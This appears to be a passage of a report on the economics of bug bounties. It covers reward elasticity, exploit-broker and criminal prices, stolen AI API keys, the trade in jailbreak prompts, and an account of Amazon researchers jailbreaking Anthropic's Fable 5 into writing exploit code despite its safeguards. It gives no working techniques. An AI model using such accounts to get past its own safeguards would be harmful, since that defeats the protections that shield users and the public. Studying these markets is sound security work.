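Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difference between professional and incidental testers. An incidental tester who comes across a flaw while using Gmail needs enough money to make reproducing and reporting it worthwhile. Raising the reward beyond that point changes little, because this person was not searching for bugs. Professionals choose where to spend their working time. Those who already knew Google's products may always have been able to find top-tier bugs but spent the weeks it would take on better-paid work. Others may have switched from another company's bounty program.

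If most testers are incidental, a large increase in rewards can produce many more of the best findings while leaving the total number of findings nearly unchanged. This explanation fits the results well, but it remains an interpretation because the researchers did not ask testers about their motives or track their work elsewhere.

Google's figures may not apply to other companies, because they may partly reflect testers switching from rival programmes. As far as the researchers know, no other major bounty raised its rewards in the second half of 2024, so Google had become more attractive than its rivals. When a productive tester leaves another company's programme for Google's, Google gains findings and the other company loses them. If every company raised its rewards at once, nobody would gain from switching, and each would probably get a smaller response than Google did.

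### Estimates from other bounties

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated that the elasticity of reports with respect to bounties was 0.1 to 0.2 for the typical programme on HackerOne, close to Google's figure for all bugs. They used more than 3,800 monthly observations from 2014 to 2020, covering over 50,000 valid reports. By their estimates, doubling the average bounty brought about half an extra report a month to a programme that typically received four a month.

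They think this understates the effect of pay, because they could not account for severity. Serious bugs take longer to find and earn more, so a month with a few serious bugs has a high average bounty but a low bug count. Ng worked for HackerOne, which benefits from the conclusion that companies with small budgets can still attract testers. But Wang and colleagues found much the same elasticity for all bugs using different data, which makes the estimate more credible.

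HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that the best testers cared most about the size of the reward and newcomers cared least. If so, an average over all valid reports is a poor guide to what a company would gain by paying more for the hardest ones.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied data from 35 public HackerOne bounties. A tester's chance of reaching a tenth find in the same programme was about one-seventieth of the chance of making a first, while total earnings after ten finds were about 25 times those after one. The expected payoff, which is the product of the two, was therefore only about a third as high at the tenth find as at the first. When finds were counted across all programmes, it was about one and a half times as high. Testers therefore do better by switching programmes when they run out of ideas.

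New programmes may draw testers away from existing ones. Maillart and colleagues found that each bounty launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect in a larger dataset that included private programmes, but a version of their study in Stanford's repository, also titled *Hacking for Good*, reports that new programmes do reduce reports to existing ones. This unresolved question matters for AI companies, several of which have launched bounties since 2023.

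To keep a tester interested in the same product, a company would have to raise rewards faster than the odds of finding another bug fall. Maillart and colleagues doubt that this is affordable, and add that it would fail if the tester had reached the limit of what they could find. They advise companies to recruit new testers rather than keep successful ones. OpenAI's loyalty bonus takes roughly the opposite approach. Google's results give some support to both, since veterans found most of the extra high-value bugs and a few newcomers were unusually productive.

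### What economic models add

*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a bounty as a race. Expert testers and criminals both search for severe flaws, while less skilled testers look only for minor ones. The company announces its rewards, everyone decides how hard to search, and the first to find a flaw takes the whole gain. A higher reward makes experts search harder, so criminals win less often.

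In this model, the best reward for a severe flaw rises by $500 for every $1,000 that a breach would cost the company. It rises by only half as much because the company pays the higher reward for every severe flaw that experts report, including those they would have reported for less. For the same reason, Google's extra findings cost more than its average reward. The best reward also falls by $500 for every $1,000 that public recognition is worth to the tester, so a company that credits testers publicly can pay them less.

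In the main version of the model, the number of testers is fixed. In an extension, a higher reward also attracts more skilled people, who would otherwise stay away because they have better alternatives. Google's few productive newcomers are consistent with this.

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models a program that experts can enter freely, and includes the company's cost of checking reports. In the model, testers join until their expected payoff, minus the effort of searching, just covers the cost of taking part. If real bounties worked this way, a higher reward would attract more testers until competition used up the gain. The company would get more searching, but hourly pay would rise only temporarily. The flat number of newcomers at Google suggests that this did not happen within six months. More newcomers arrived in 2025, but Wang and colleagues can't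 tell whether the money or better tools attracted them.

Each extra finding costs more than its reward because staff also have to check the reports. Trail of Bits said that some large public programmes receive 20 to 25 reports for each one that earns money. If an engineer spends half an hour on each report, checking adds roughly $620 to $780 per paid finding at the median analyst's wage. This is small compared with $16,800 for a high-merit report, but more than the average reward in OpenAI's security programme in early 2026.

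Oyama and colleagues use illustrative numbers rather than data, and they warn that the elasticity estimates they rely on predate AI tools. HackerOne makes a different recommendation in *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes a model built with researchers from MIT and Harvard. It concludes that price alone does not control the market for flaws, and that defenders can deplete attackers' stock of flaws more efficiently by rewarding tools and techniques for finding them.

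### How AI flaws may differ

Google's results probably apply best to prompt injection, which professionals can choose to work on instead of ordinary security flaws. Jailbreak bounties differ in several ways that could make testers' response to higher pay weaker or harder to detect.

Companies choose who takes part in these programmes, so a higher reward may attract more applicants without adding testers. This may not matter much if a few people produce most of the findings and the company can recognise them when choosing testers, though Google did not have to identify its best newcomers in advance.

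The payment rule can also limit how much a higher reward increases the number of paid findings. The April 2026 terms of OpenAI's biology programme committed the company to paying for only one universal jailbreak, whatever the size of the prize. A higher prize could still make success more likely or bring it sooner, so the time to the first jailbreak and the hours of testing would be better measures than the number of paid findings.

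Confidentiality agreements also affect how much a company should pay. Gal-Or and colleagues' formula implies that if secrecy prevents a tester from getting recognition worth $10,000, the company should add $5,000 to the reward. The right increase may be smaller for most testers, since those in Akgul and colleagues' survey ranked reputation low.

The idea of a race fits jailbreaks less well. Gal-Or and colleagues assume that a company notices and closes a flaw once a criminal exploits it. But someone who quietly uses a jailbreak from their own account may go undetected for months, and a tester's report of the same method is still valuable during that time. The model therefore probably understates what such a report is worth.

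Finally, the supply of flaws may be different for AI systems. At Google, top-tier and high-merit bugs became less frequent again in late 2025, perhaps because testers had already found the easier ones. Jailbreakers get a new target every few months, when a new model or safeguard is released. But if a higher reward mostly brought in variants of known jailbreaks, the number of findings would rise much faster than the company's knowledge of its system's flaws.

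### OpenAI's 2026 increases as a test

OpenAI doubled its biology jailbreak prize on 9 July 2026 and kept GPT-5.5 open for another 18 days, so testers could attack the same model for twice the money. Researchers could study the effect of this change. OpenAI could compare how many people worked on GPT-5.5, and for how long, before and after the announcement. The period is short, and many testers probably moved to GPT-5.6, so OpenAI would need to publish separate figures for each model.

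The larger security rewards that OpenAI announced in November 2026 would allow a test closer to Google's. For that, the company would have to publish monthly counts of valid findings by severity and product, the average reward for each group, and the number of reports it rejected. Anonymous identifiers for testers would show whether veterans or newcomers had responded to the higher rewards. OpenAI should date each finding by its submission date, because it also paid the higher rates on some reports submitted before testers knew about the increase.

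OpenAI rewarded about 17 flaws a month in the year to March 2026. If average rewards rose fourfold and the elasticity was 0.2, as at Google, the total would rise by 60% to about 28 a month. That increase would be distinguishable from chance within half a year.

The findings that OpenAI most wants are much rarer. If testers had been making one exceptional find a year and the increase in rewards raised that to two, OpenAI would need about 24 years of data from before the change and another 24 from after it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would do better to study high and critical findings together, or to pool its data with other companies'.

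The effect of the money would also be hard to separate from that of other changes. On the day OpenAI announced the new rewards, it also said it was planning a security sprint in which the firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's systems. If Cathedral finds flaws first, outside testers will have fewer left to report, even if they work harder. Google has also changed its rewards for Android and Chrome, which may draw some professionals towards or away from OpenAI. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) treats Google's changes as a response to AI-assisted bug hunting. The obvious comparison group is OpenAI's safety programme, whose rewards stayed the same in November, but it had paid for only six findings in its first three months.

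OpenAI could measure the effect of its next reward increase more clearly by raising rewards for a random half of its products a few months before the rest. Outside events would affect both halves alike. Testers might move to the products with higher rewards, which would make the effect look larger than it was, but the company could check whether the number of findings dropped in the products whose rewards had stayed the same.

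## Selling a flaw instead of reporting it

A higher bounty may also affect what people do with flaws they have already found. They can report a flaw, publish it to make a name for themselves, use it, keep it, or sell it to criminals or an exploit broker. Exploit brokers are firms that buy unreported flaws and resell them, usually to governments. In many countries, testers can legally sell brokers a flaw they found lawfully, so brokers are a more serious rival to bounties than criminals.

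Keeping a flaw can be sensible if a tester hopes to find a second one that makes it more serious, as Hacktron AI's testers did at OpenAI, or is waiting for a contest with better prizes. Someone else may report it first, but for ordinary software that risk may be small. Casey Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, cites 2017 figures from the research organisation RAND, in which secret flaws typically stayed usable for about 6.9 years and other people found only 5.7% of them in a year. He thinks flaws don't last as long now. (Casey Ellis founded Bugcrowd and is not the Ryan Ellis who studied HackerOne's programmes.) A jailbreak is riskier to keep because the company may replace the model within months.

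### Comparing a bounty with a sale

A tester does better by reporting a flaw than by selling it if:

bounty × chance of payment + reputation > sale price × chance of payment − legal risk − moral cost

The chance of payment differs because a company may reject or downgrade a report, while a criminal may take the flaw and disappear without paying. Legal risk is the chance of punishment multiplied by the loss it would cause the tester. Moral cost is the amount the tester would give up to avoid helping someone do harm.

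Suppose a tester finds a critical flaw in an AI company's account system. The $30,000 bounty in the table is OpenAI's base reward for a critical flaw in a core product. The other figures are assumptions.

| | Reporting | Selling to a criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of payment | 80% | 50% |
| Expected payment | $24,000 | $50,000 |
| Reputation | $5,000 | $0 |
| Legal risk (5% chance of losing $500,000) | $0 | −$25,000 |
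| Moral cost | $0 | −$10,000 |
| Total | $29,000 | $15,000 |

The tester would choose the bounty even though the criminal offers more than three times as much. To change the tester's mind, the criminal would have to offer over $128,000, or about 4.3 times the bounty.

The answer depends heavily on the tester. Selling is worth the full $50,000 to someone who has no qualms about it and lives where the police ignore such sales, and the company would have to raise its bounty to $56,250 to match that. The company could also make payment more certain. Raising the chance of payment from 80% to 100% adds $6,000 to the value of reporting, as much as adding $7,500 to the bounty.

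The formula leaves out the extra work that a sale may need. A bounty pays for a flaw and some proof that it is real, while brokers usually want an exploit, which is finished code that reliably uses the flaw. If finishing the code takes 200 hours and the tester could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, selling is worth $20,000 less. The formula also assumes the tester must choose one option, but a dishonest tester could sell a flaw to criminals and report it a month later.

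### What brokers buy

Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, publishes a price list. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, from the business arm of the security company Trend Micro, compiled these prices from public lists in early 2026:

| What the exploit does | Crowdfense's price |
|---|---|
| Takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner | $5 million to $7 million |
| Takes over an Android phone without any action by its owner | $5 million |
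| Takes over a phone through Chrome after one click | $2 million to $3 million |
| Takes over a desktop computer through Chrome | $1.5 million |
| Takes over a Windows computer without any action by its user | $1 million |
| Runs an attacker's code on a WordPress website | $500,000 |
| Runs an attacker's code on a Cisco or Fortinet device | $100,000 |
| Runs an attacker's code on a D-Link or Netgear home router | $50,000 |

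The most expensive exploits combine several flaws, because an attacker has to get through every layer of a phone's protection. A tester with one flaw in Chrome therefore can't expect $2 million for it.

TrendAI overstates the disadvantage of reporting a phone flaw by comparing Crowdfense's phone prices with prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by TrendAI's own Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to the companies that can fix them. Crowdfense pays roughly 20 to 40 times as much as the contest, but Apple's own bounty is far larger than the contest's prizes. According to Casey Ellis, Apple raised its maximum for a complete set of flaws to $2 million in 2025, so Crowdfense's iPhone prices are about 2.5 to 3.5 times Apple's. In the worked example, the tester turned down a price 3.3 times the bounty, but mostly because of the risk of prosecution. A tester who can legally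 sell to a broker doesn't face that risk, so they will often do so unless they care who uses the exploit.

These prices are offers, and actual sales may pay much less. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks brokers' lists below leaked invoices, government disclosures and well-sourced journalism as evidence of price. One of its better-supported figures is the $900,000 that the Australian firm Azimuth earned for unlocking the iPhone of an attacker in San Bernardino, California. Lists can also understate prices. SecurityWeek reports that in 2023 Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offered up to $20 million for phone exploits, while Crowdfense seemed to offer at most $3 million. Operation Zero's head, Sergey Zelenyuk, said his rivals probably paid more than their outdated lists showed.

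Middlemen and staged payments reduce what the seller receives. Casey Ellis cites a former broker who took a 15% to 17% commission. Buyers paid part of the price after checking the exploit for about two weeks and the rest over three to six months. Suppose a tester sells an exploit for $1 million, with 40% due after the check and the rest in six monthly instalments. If the contract lets the buyer stop paying once the manufacturer fixes the flaw, and the fix comes after three instalments, the tester gets $700,000, or $595,000 after a 15% commission.

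### Whether brokers want flaws in AI systems

The categories that TrendAI took from the lists of Crowdfense and Zerodium, an older broker, include no AI products. One likely reason is that an AI company runs its models on its own servers, so it can fix a flaw for every user at once. A phone maker has to wait for people to install an update, and until then the exploit still works on many phones.

Brokers may still be interested. When the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026, it said the group had also sought ways to extract private data from people using AI applications, according to Hackread's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Over Stolen US Cyber Tools*. This suggests spies want the private data people share with chatbots, though the Treasury's account doesn't include a price.

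The price of a hacked email account gives a rough idea of what private ChatGPT conversations might be worth. According to Casey Ellis, US prosecutors said in 2025 that i-Soon, a Chinese contractor, charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. OpenAI paid Parameter Labs' testers $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private conversations. If a government would pay as much for one person's conversations as i-Soon charged for one person's email, the flaw would have been worth more to a spy than OpenAI paid for it. But i-Soon was selling completed break-ins, which took work and carried risk. A broker would pay much less for a flaw that OpenAI might fix the next day.

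Some lawful buyers want flaws in AI products, so a tester whom an AI company turns away may find another buyer. The targets at Pwn2Own's 2026 contest in Berlin included OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and Trend Micro says five teams tried to break into Codex. 0DIN collects reports of jailbreaks and sells access to them before publishing them. It says these are the same reports that AI companies use for repairs.

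### The Trenchant executive

Peter Williams's sale of stolen exploits to Operation Zero is the best-documented recent case of someone selling exploits to a hostile buyer. Williams was an executive at Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris that builds hacking tools for the United States and its allies. Trenchant grew out of two Australian firms, including Azimuth. Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole eight exploit components from Trenchant's secure network and sold them to Operation Zero.

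Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* gives prices from court documents. Williams agreed to sell the first item for $240,000, the second for $2 million and the eighth for $500,000. He could have earned more than $4 million in total under the contracts, some of it depending on later updates and support, but he collected only about $1.3 million. Casey Ellis divides the $1.3 million by eight to get $162,000 per exploit and contrasts that with Operation Zero's advertised maximum of $20 million. This exaggerates the difference because he counts only what Williams received, while the agreed prices averaged at least $500,000.

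Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and a US judge later sentenced him to 87 months in prison. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he also had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods, and he admitted the thefts cost his employer $35 million. Trenchant had paid him more than $775,000 in 2024. At that rate, he would lose about $5.6 million in pay over 87 months, more than the $4 million he hoped to get from the broker.

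Bounties probably played no part in Williams's decision to sell the flaws. He didn't discover them, and he couldn't have reported them to the software makers without destroying his employer's products and risking exposure. His legal alternative was to keep his well-paid job. In a letter to the court, he said he had been suffering from burnout, depression and financial difficulties. He acknowledged that burnout and depression hadn't caused his crimes, but offered his mental state as an explanation for his poor judgement. Prosecutors blamed his taste for luxury and said he chose Operation Zero because it paid the highest rates on the open market. But he started selling before Operation Zero announced its $20 million maximum in September 2023.

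The case shows how little control a seller has over where an exploit goes. Williams learned that a South Korean broker was reselling some of the code he had sold to Operation Zero, and according to Zero Day, that code may have reached criminal groups. The US sanctions have since made it legally riskier to sell to Operation Zero. According to MeriTalk, they generally prohibit Americans from doing business with the company, even to sell flaws they found themselves.

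### What criminals pay for exploits

Prices on criminal forums are far lower. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) found a median price of $100 and a maximum of $4,400 for exploits and similar goods on the forums it examined. In a Russian market that admitted only approved members, the median was $2,000 and the maximum $8,000. The $100 median is below the $250 minimum reward in OpenAI's safety programme, but the $2,000 median is more than three times the $591 average that OpenAI's security programme paid in early 2026.

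The comparison is loose because forum sellers often repackage exploits for known flaws, which would earn nothing from a bounty. The difference between the two markets also suggests that the best exploits sell in private, where researchers can't see the prices. A tester could probably sell a new and serious flaw for more than $8,000, but would first have to find a criminal who could pay and convince them that it worked.

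Buyers are hard to persuade because fraud is common. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (April 2026) recorded an unverified dark-web offer of a complete iPhone exploit for $17,000, or as little as $900 if the buyer let the seller offer it to others too. Crowdfense would pay at least $5 million for an exploit that took over a current iPhone without any action by its owner. The seller was therefore lying, offering something much weaker, or unaware of what the exploit was worth. Honest sellers have to compete with offers like this, which lowers the price a cautious buyer will pay.

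### Stolen and resold model access

Much of the criminal trade around AI is in access to models. AI companies charge software developers by the token, a small piece of text, and identify them by secret keys. Anyone who steals a key can use the model at the key owner's expense or sell that access to others.

The site Poison Claude sells access to Anthropic's models for 5% to 15% of the official price, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. It opens accounts that come with free credit and routes customers' requests through them. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that another site, silver.inc, sold stolen access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% off. Techzine adds that the victims pay the full retail price, so if silver.inc's customers use $10,000 worth of a model through stolen keys, the site takes in $4,000 to $6,000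 and the victims are billed $10,000.

Not all the buyers are criminals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes demand for unofficial access partly to researchers and students who can't afford official prices or live where AI companies don't offer their models. They may not get what they pay for. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested services that pass customers' requests on to a model. They flagged seven of ten low-price services for behaving differently from the official service, and two of the ten that charged the official price or more.

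Some of the discounts were also smaller than they looked. For identical requests, five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service, and at least one charged for them. If a service advertises 90% off but bills a 1,000-token request for an extra 4,200 tokens, the customer pays 52% of the official price for the input. If it bills for an extra 60,000, the customer pays about six times the official price.

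This market gives a few testers an alternative to reporting. Someone who finds a flaw that exposes an AI company's customer keys could sell the keys. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, says resellers need large numbers of them because they can't profit if they buy tokens at full price. But a tester would be competing with thieves who already supply plenty and give away samples. Okta, which sells login software, studied a batch of stolen login data that someone had released for free in August 2026 to attract subscribers, and it filled 5,871 folders.

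### Jailbroken chatbots and traded prompts

Criminals also sell chatbots without safety rules, some of which are ordinary models with a jailbreak attached. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied how criminals use AI, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages. They found that most criminals who had adopted AI used mainstream products, and that people had overstated how important jailbroken chatbots were for teaching hacking. They also found that beginners got little from AI coding tools, because they could already copy ready-made scripts. The study appeared before Anthropic released the far more capable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so demand for jailbreaks may have grown since.

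Free substitutes also keep the price down. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums for uses of uncensored models, which people can download and run without safety rules. Skilled users were sharing instructions for building a private chatbot from these models, for people who didn't want to pay for a criminal one, and one user posted a working script. A seller can therefore charge little more than a customer would pay to avoid an afternoon of setup, unless the jailbroken model is much better than the free ones.

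Some people trade in jailbreak prompts. The security company Kaspersky counted 249 offers to distribute or sell sets of these prompts in 2023, according to Claremont Graduate University (2025). The count includes both free and paid offers and doesn't measure sales.

People also published many jailbreaks without being paid. From early 2023 to 2024, a website called JailbreakChat let users post jailbreaks and vote on them. It listed the most popular ones first, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025). *Do Anything Now* (2023) found that jailbreaks usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Some Discord users shared their jailbreaks with strangers but asked that nobody repost them, so that they could keep using the jailbreaks undetected.

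### Why a jailbreak is hard to sell

A jailbreak is often just text, so the buyer can copy and resell it within minutes. The seller also has trouble proving that it works without giving it away. The seller could run the buyer's questions through the model and show only the answers, but then the buyer may pay for the answers and never need the jailbreak.

A jailbreak may not last long either. Every use passes through the AI company's servers, where staff can look for unusual requests, whereas a phone exploit runs on the victim's device, where the phone maker can't see it. If a secret method is worth $1,000 a month to its buyer, it is worth about $83,000 over the 6.9 years that RAND found for ordinary flaws, but only $3,000 if the AI company blocks it after three months. Some jailbreaks last longer, especially if nobody reports them and the company responds slowly.

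The potential buyers are few and dangerous. Most testers would refuse at any price to help someone who wants a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, and a seller could face charges far more serious than computer crime. There seems to be no published record of anyone paying for a universal jailbreak of a leading model outside a bounty or a contract to test it.

With most jailbreaks, testers choose between reporting and publishing. Suppose a tester expects the attention from publishing a jailbreak to bring in $5,000 of new work, and a private bounty's confidentiality agreement would rule out publishing. For reporting to pay better on average, the bounty has to be more than $10,000 if the chance of payment is 50%, and more than $50,000 if the chance is 10%. The most OpenAI pays for a universal biology jailbreak is $50,000. Most testers may value attention less than this, since those in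 Akgul and colleagues' survey ranked reputation low. For them, a modest bounty with a good chance of payment would be enough.

Jailbreaks could become more valuable as models improve. If a jailbreak let a buyer use the strongest model for hacking, the buyer could find exploits worth $100,000 or more each. The jailbreak would then be worth a share of those profits, unless a freely available model could do the same work.

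### The jailbreak that led to export controls

In June 2026, a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 cost the company far more than any bounty it had offered. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

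Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

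The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, after government approval on 26 June. Press accounts vary slightly. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, counts 19 days to the lifting of the controls, while Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds down.

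Anthropic says the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. It trained a new automated filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have been worried about what else the method could do. But if the tests are right, someone who already had one of those weaker models would have gained almost nothing by buying this jailbreak.

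Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a figure for lost revenue. If the two models would have brought in $1 million a day, the suspension cost about $19 million, more than 500 times Anthropic's maximum reward of $35,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology. At $100,000 a day, the loss would still be 54 times that reward. The real loss depends on how many customers switched to Anthropic's other models, which remained available, and how many left.

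A larger bounty would probably not have prevented this. The researchers worked for Amazon, one of Anthropic's security partners, and presumably earned a salary regardless of what they found. After the episode, Anthropic opened its unpaid channel for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks in Fable 5.

The episode also gives little reason to base rewards on what a flaw costs the company. Most of the cost here came from the government's response, which a tester could not have predicted and which had little to do with what the model could help an attacker do. If companies paid on that basis, testers would earn the most for the flaws that caused the most alarm.

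Anthropic and its partners propose to grade a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could use it in an attack and how easily others could find it. The first three would also raise its price on a criminal market, but being easy to find would lower it, since nobody pays much for a jailbreak that is already online. A well-known jailbreak can therefore be a serious problem for the company but sell for little.

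In the other cases too, the victim lost more than the seller gained. Trenchant lost $35 million over exploits that Williams agreed to sell for about $4 million, and the owner of a stolen key pays the full price for model use that a thief sells at a discount. In principle, a company could usually outbid a criminal and still save money, but it would have to offer the same reward to every honest tester who would have accepted less.

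### Whether low bounties drive testers to criminals

To show that low pay drives testers to sell flaws to criminals, a researcher would need examples of people who found a flaw, decided the bounty was too small and sold the flaw to a criminal instead. The Williams case doesn't fit because he was selling stolen goods. People who do fit have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

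Surveys record only what people say about their motives. Akgul and colleagues' survey, in which money ranked only narrowly ahead of learning, also missed anyone who had given up bounties to sell flaws elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues argue that newcomers to cybercrime value friendship and belonging to a community as much as the skills they learn. If so, many of them never compared a bounty with a criminal's offer.

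Testers' behavior is somewhat better evidence. Since 2005 the Zero Day Initiative has bought thousands of flaws from testers, even though some brokers pay far more. TrendAI, which runs it, suggests that sellers value the guarantee that nobody will misuse their discoveries. This fits the idea that testers will accept less money to avoid a sale they think is wrong. But many of them may have had a single flaw rather than the complete exploit that a broker wants, so they may never have had a better offer.

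Criminal demand also seems too limited to draw many testers away. The criminal underground relies mostly on old exploits and ready-made tools and rarely produces new kinds of flaws, according to Hughes and colleagues. Casey Ellis adds that a ransomware gang wants access to a victim's network and will use a stolen password if that is cheaper than a new exploit. For ordinary criminals, a tester's discovery is one of several ways in, and often an expensive one. Governments have fewer substitutes when they want to read a particular person's phone, which helps explain why they pay millions.

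There is no good natural experiment on whether higher bounties draw testers back from brokers. Google's 2024 bounty increase brought in more of the most valuable reports, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether any of those testers would otherwise have sold to a broker. Brokers' prices have risen too. SecurityWeek attributes the high price of phone exploits partly to better defences, which make the exploits harder to build, so brokers' prices can rise even if no company has raised its bounty.

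Counting attacks would not answer the question quickly, because an attack in 2027 may use a flaw that someone sold in 2022. If secret flaws last as long as RAND found, nearly nine in ten of those that brokers now hold would still work a year later, even if every tester stopped selling to them today.

The sanctions on Operation Zero may offer a better test. In February 2026, they raised the legal risk of selling to one important buyer without changing any bounty. If some American testers had been selling to it, serious reports to phone and browser makers might have risen afterwards in the United States relative to countries where the sanctions have less force. Apple and Google have the data to check this. But a small effect would be hard to see, and few Americans are likely to have dealt with a Russian broker.

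There is no evidence either way on sales of flaws in AI systems to criminals. Researchers could at least study publication, which leaves a public record. For example, Anthropic could start paying for cyberattack jailbreaks and compare how many new ones appeared on public forums before and after the change. It could also count how many of those someone had already reported to it.

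## What AI bug-finding tools do to the price of a report

AI tools can search code, suggest a flaw and write the report for very little money, but someone at the company still has to check whether the flaw is real. As reports become cheaper for testers to produce, the company's total cost of checking them rises. In 2026 this led several large programmes to cut rewards, restrict who could report, or stop paying altogether.

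### The cost of checking a report

What a company spends on checking depends on how many reports its engineers read for each real flaw:

checking cost per valid report = cost of checking one report ÷ share of reports that are valid

Suppose a company spends $100 to check each report, which buys a little over an hour and a half of a median American security analyst's time. If 5% of reports are valid, the company spends $2,000 on checking for each valid one, before it pays any bounty. At 15% the cost falls to $667, and at 50% to $200.

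The tester doesn't pay this cost and has little reason to think about it. Suppose a tester spends $1 on model use to generate a report and submits it unchecked. If the reward is $500, the tester makes money on average if the report has more than a 0.2% chance of earning it. If every report had only that chance, the company would spend $50,000 on checking for each real flaw. A plausible report used to take hours to write, which discouraged most people from sending in guesses.

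Some AI-generated bug reports come from the companies that make the models. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OSS Scanner, a tool that sends reports no person has reviewed to open-source projects that agree to receive them. The projects learn about flaws sooner, but they have to check the reports themselves.

### Curl before and after its bounty

Curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its developers opened a bounty in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. In most years more than 15% of reports were real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, blamed both "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written reports, and people whom AI had misled in less obvious ways. He describes the decline on his blog, in posts including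 *The pressure*.

Stenberg first tried to keep the bounty. According to LWN, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He decided against charging a fee for submitting reports, because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would put off some people with real findings. Curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. It moved its reporting to GitHub, found that system inadequate, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without offering rewards.

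The worthless reports then largely disappeared, but the total number of reports kept growing. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg put the confirmed share at 15–16%. Many of the other reports identified ordinary bugs worth fixing. Curl was soon receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate.

The table converts these ratios into approximate yearly figures, assuming one report a day in 2026 and the same hypothetical cost of $100 to check each one. The 2025 row uses 5%, the upper limit of Stenberg's figure.

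| Year | Reports | Share confirmed | Confirmed flaws | Total checking cost | Checking cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 81 | 15% | 12 | $8,100 | $670 |
| 2025 | 183 | 5% | 9 | $18,300 | $2,000 |
| 2026 | 365 | 15.5% | 57 | $36,500 | $650 |

The estimate of 57 flaws is close to Stenberg's projection of at least 60 for the year. Better reports solved the problem of wasted work, but curl's developers now have more to do than ever. Checking each confirmed flaw takes about as much work as it did in 2024, while the total work is four and a half times as high.

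The $100 is probably too low for curl. Stenberg writes that he spends almost all his days on these reports, including writing patches and public advisories. If that means 40 hours a week on seven reports, each report takes nearly six hours, and each confirmed flaw takes about 37. At the median analyst's wage, that is roughly $2,300 of work per flaw, twice the average reward curl used to pay, so ending the bounty removed the smaller of the two costs.

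Stenberg suspected that the money had attracted the worthless reports, but the evidence is mixed. According to HackerOne's figures, comparable open-source projects that also paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw flat or slightly falling numbers of reports while curl's soared. AI tools were also improving when curl stopped paying. In an informal poll, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, whose maker pays bounties, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. Better tools probably explain most of the rise in valid reports, while the missing reward may help explain why the worthless ones did not return.

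Curl no longer pays for reports, yet it gets over four times as many reports of real flaws a year as it averaged when it did. This is strong evidence that some flaws will be reported without a reward, but the evidence covers only minor flaws. Curl's last high-severity vulnerability dates from October 2023, and every one found since has been of low or medium severity.

### Google's open-source freeze

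Google kept paying for flaws in the open-source software it releases, such as the programming language Go, and kept receiving worthless reports. Wang and colleagues had used this programme as one of two stable comparisons for 2023 and 2024. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme because automated submissions had risen sharply and the "vast majority" were invalid. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, adds that Google will still process reports that arrived before that date and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

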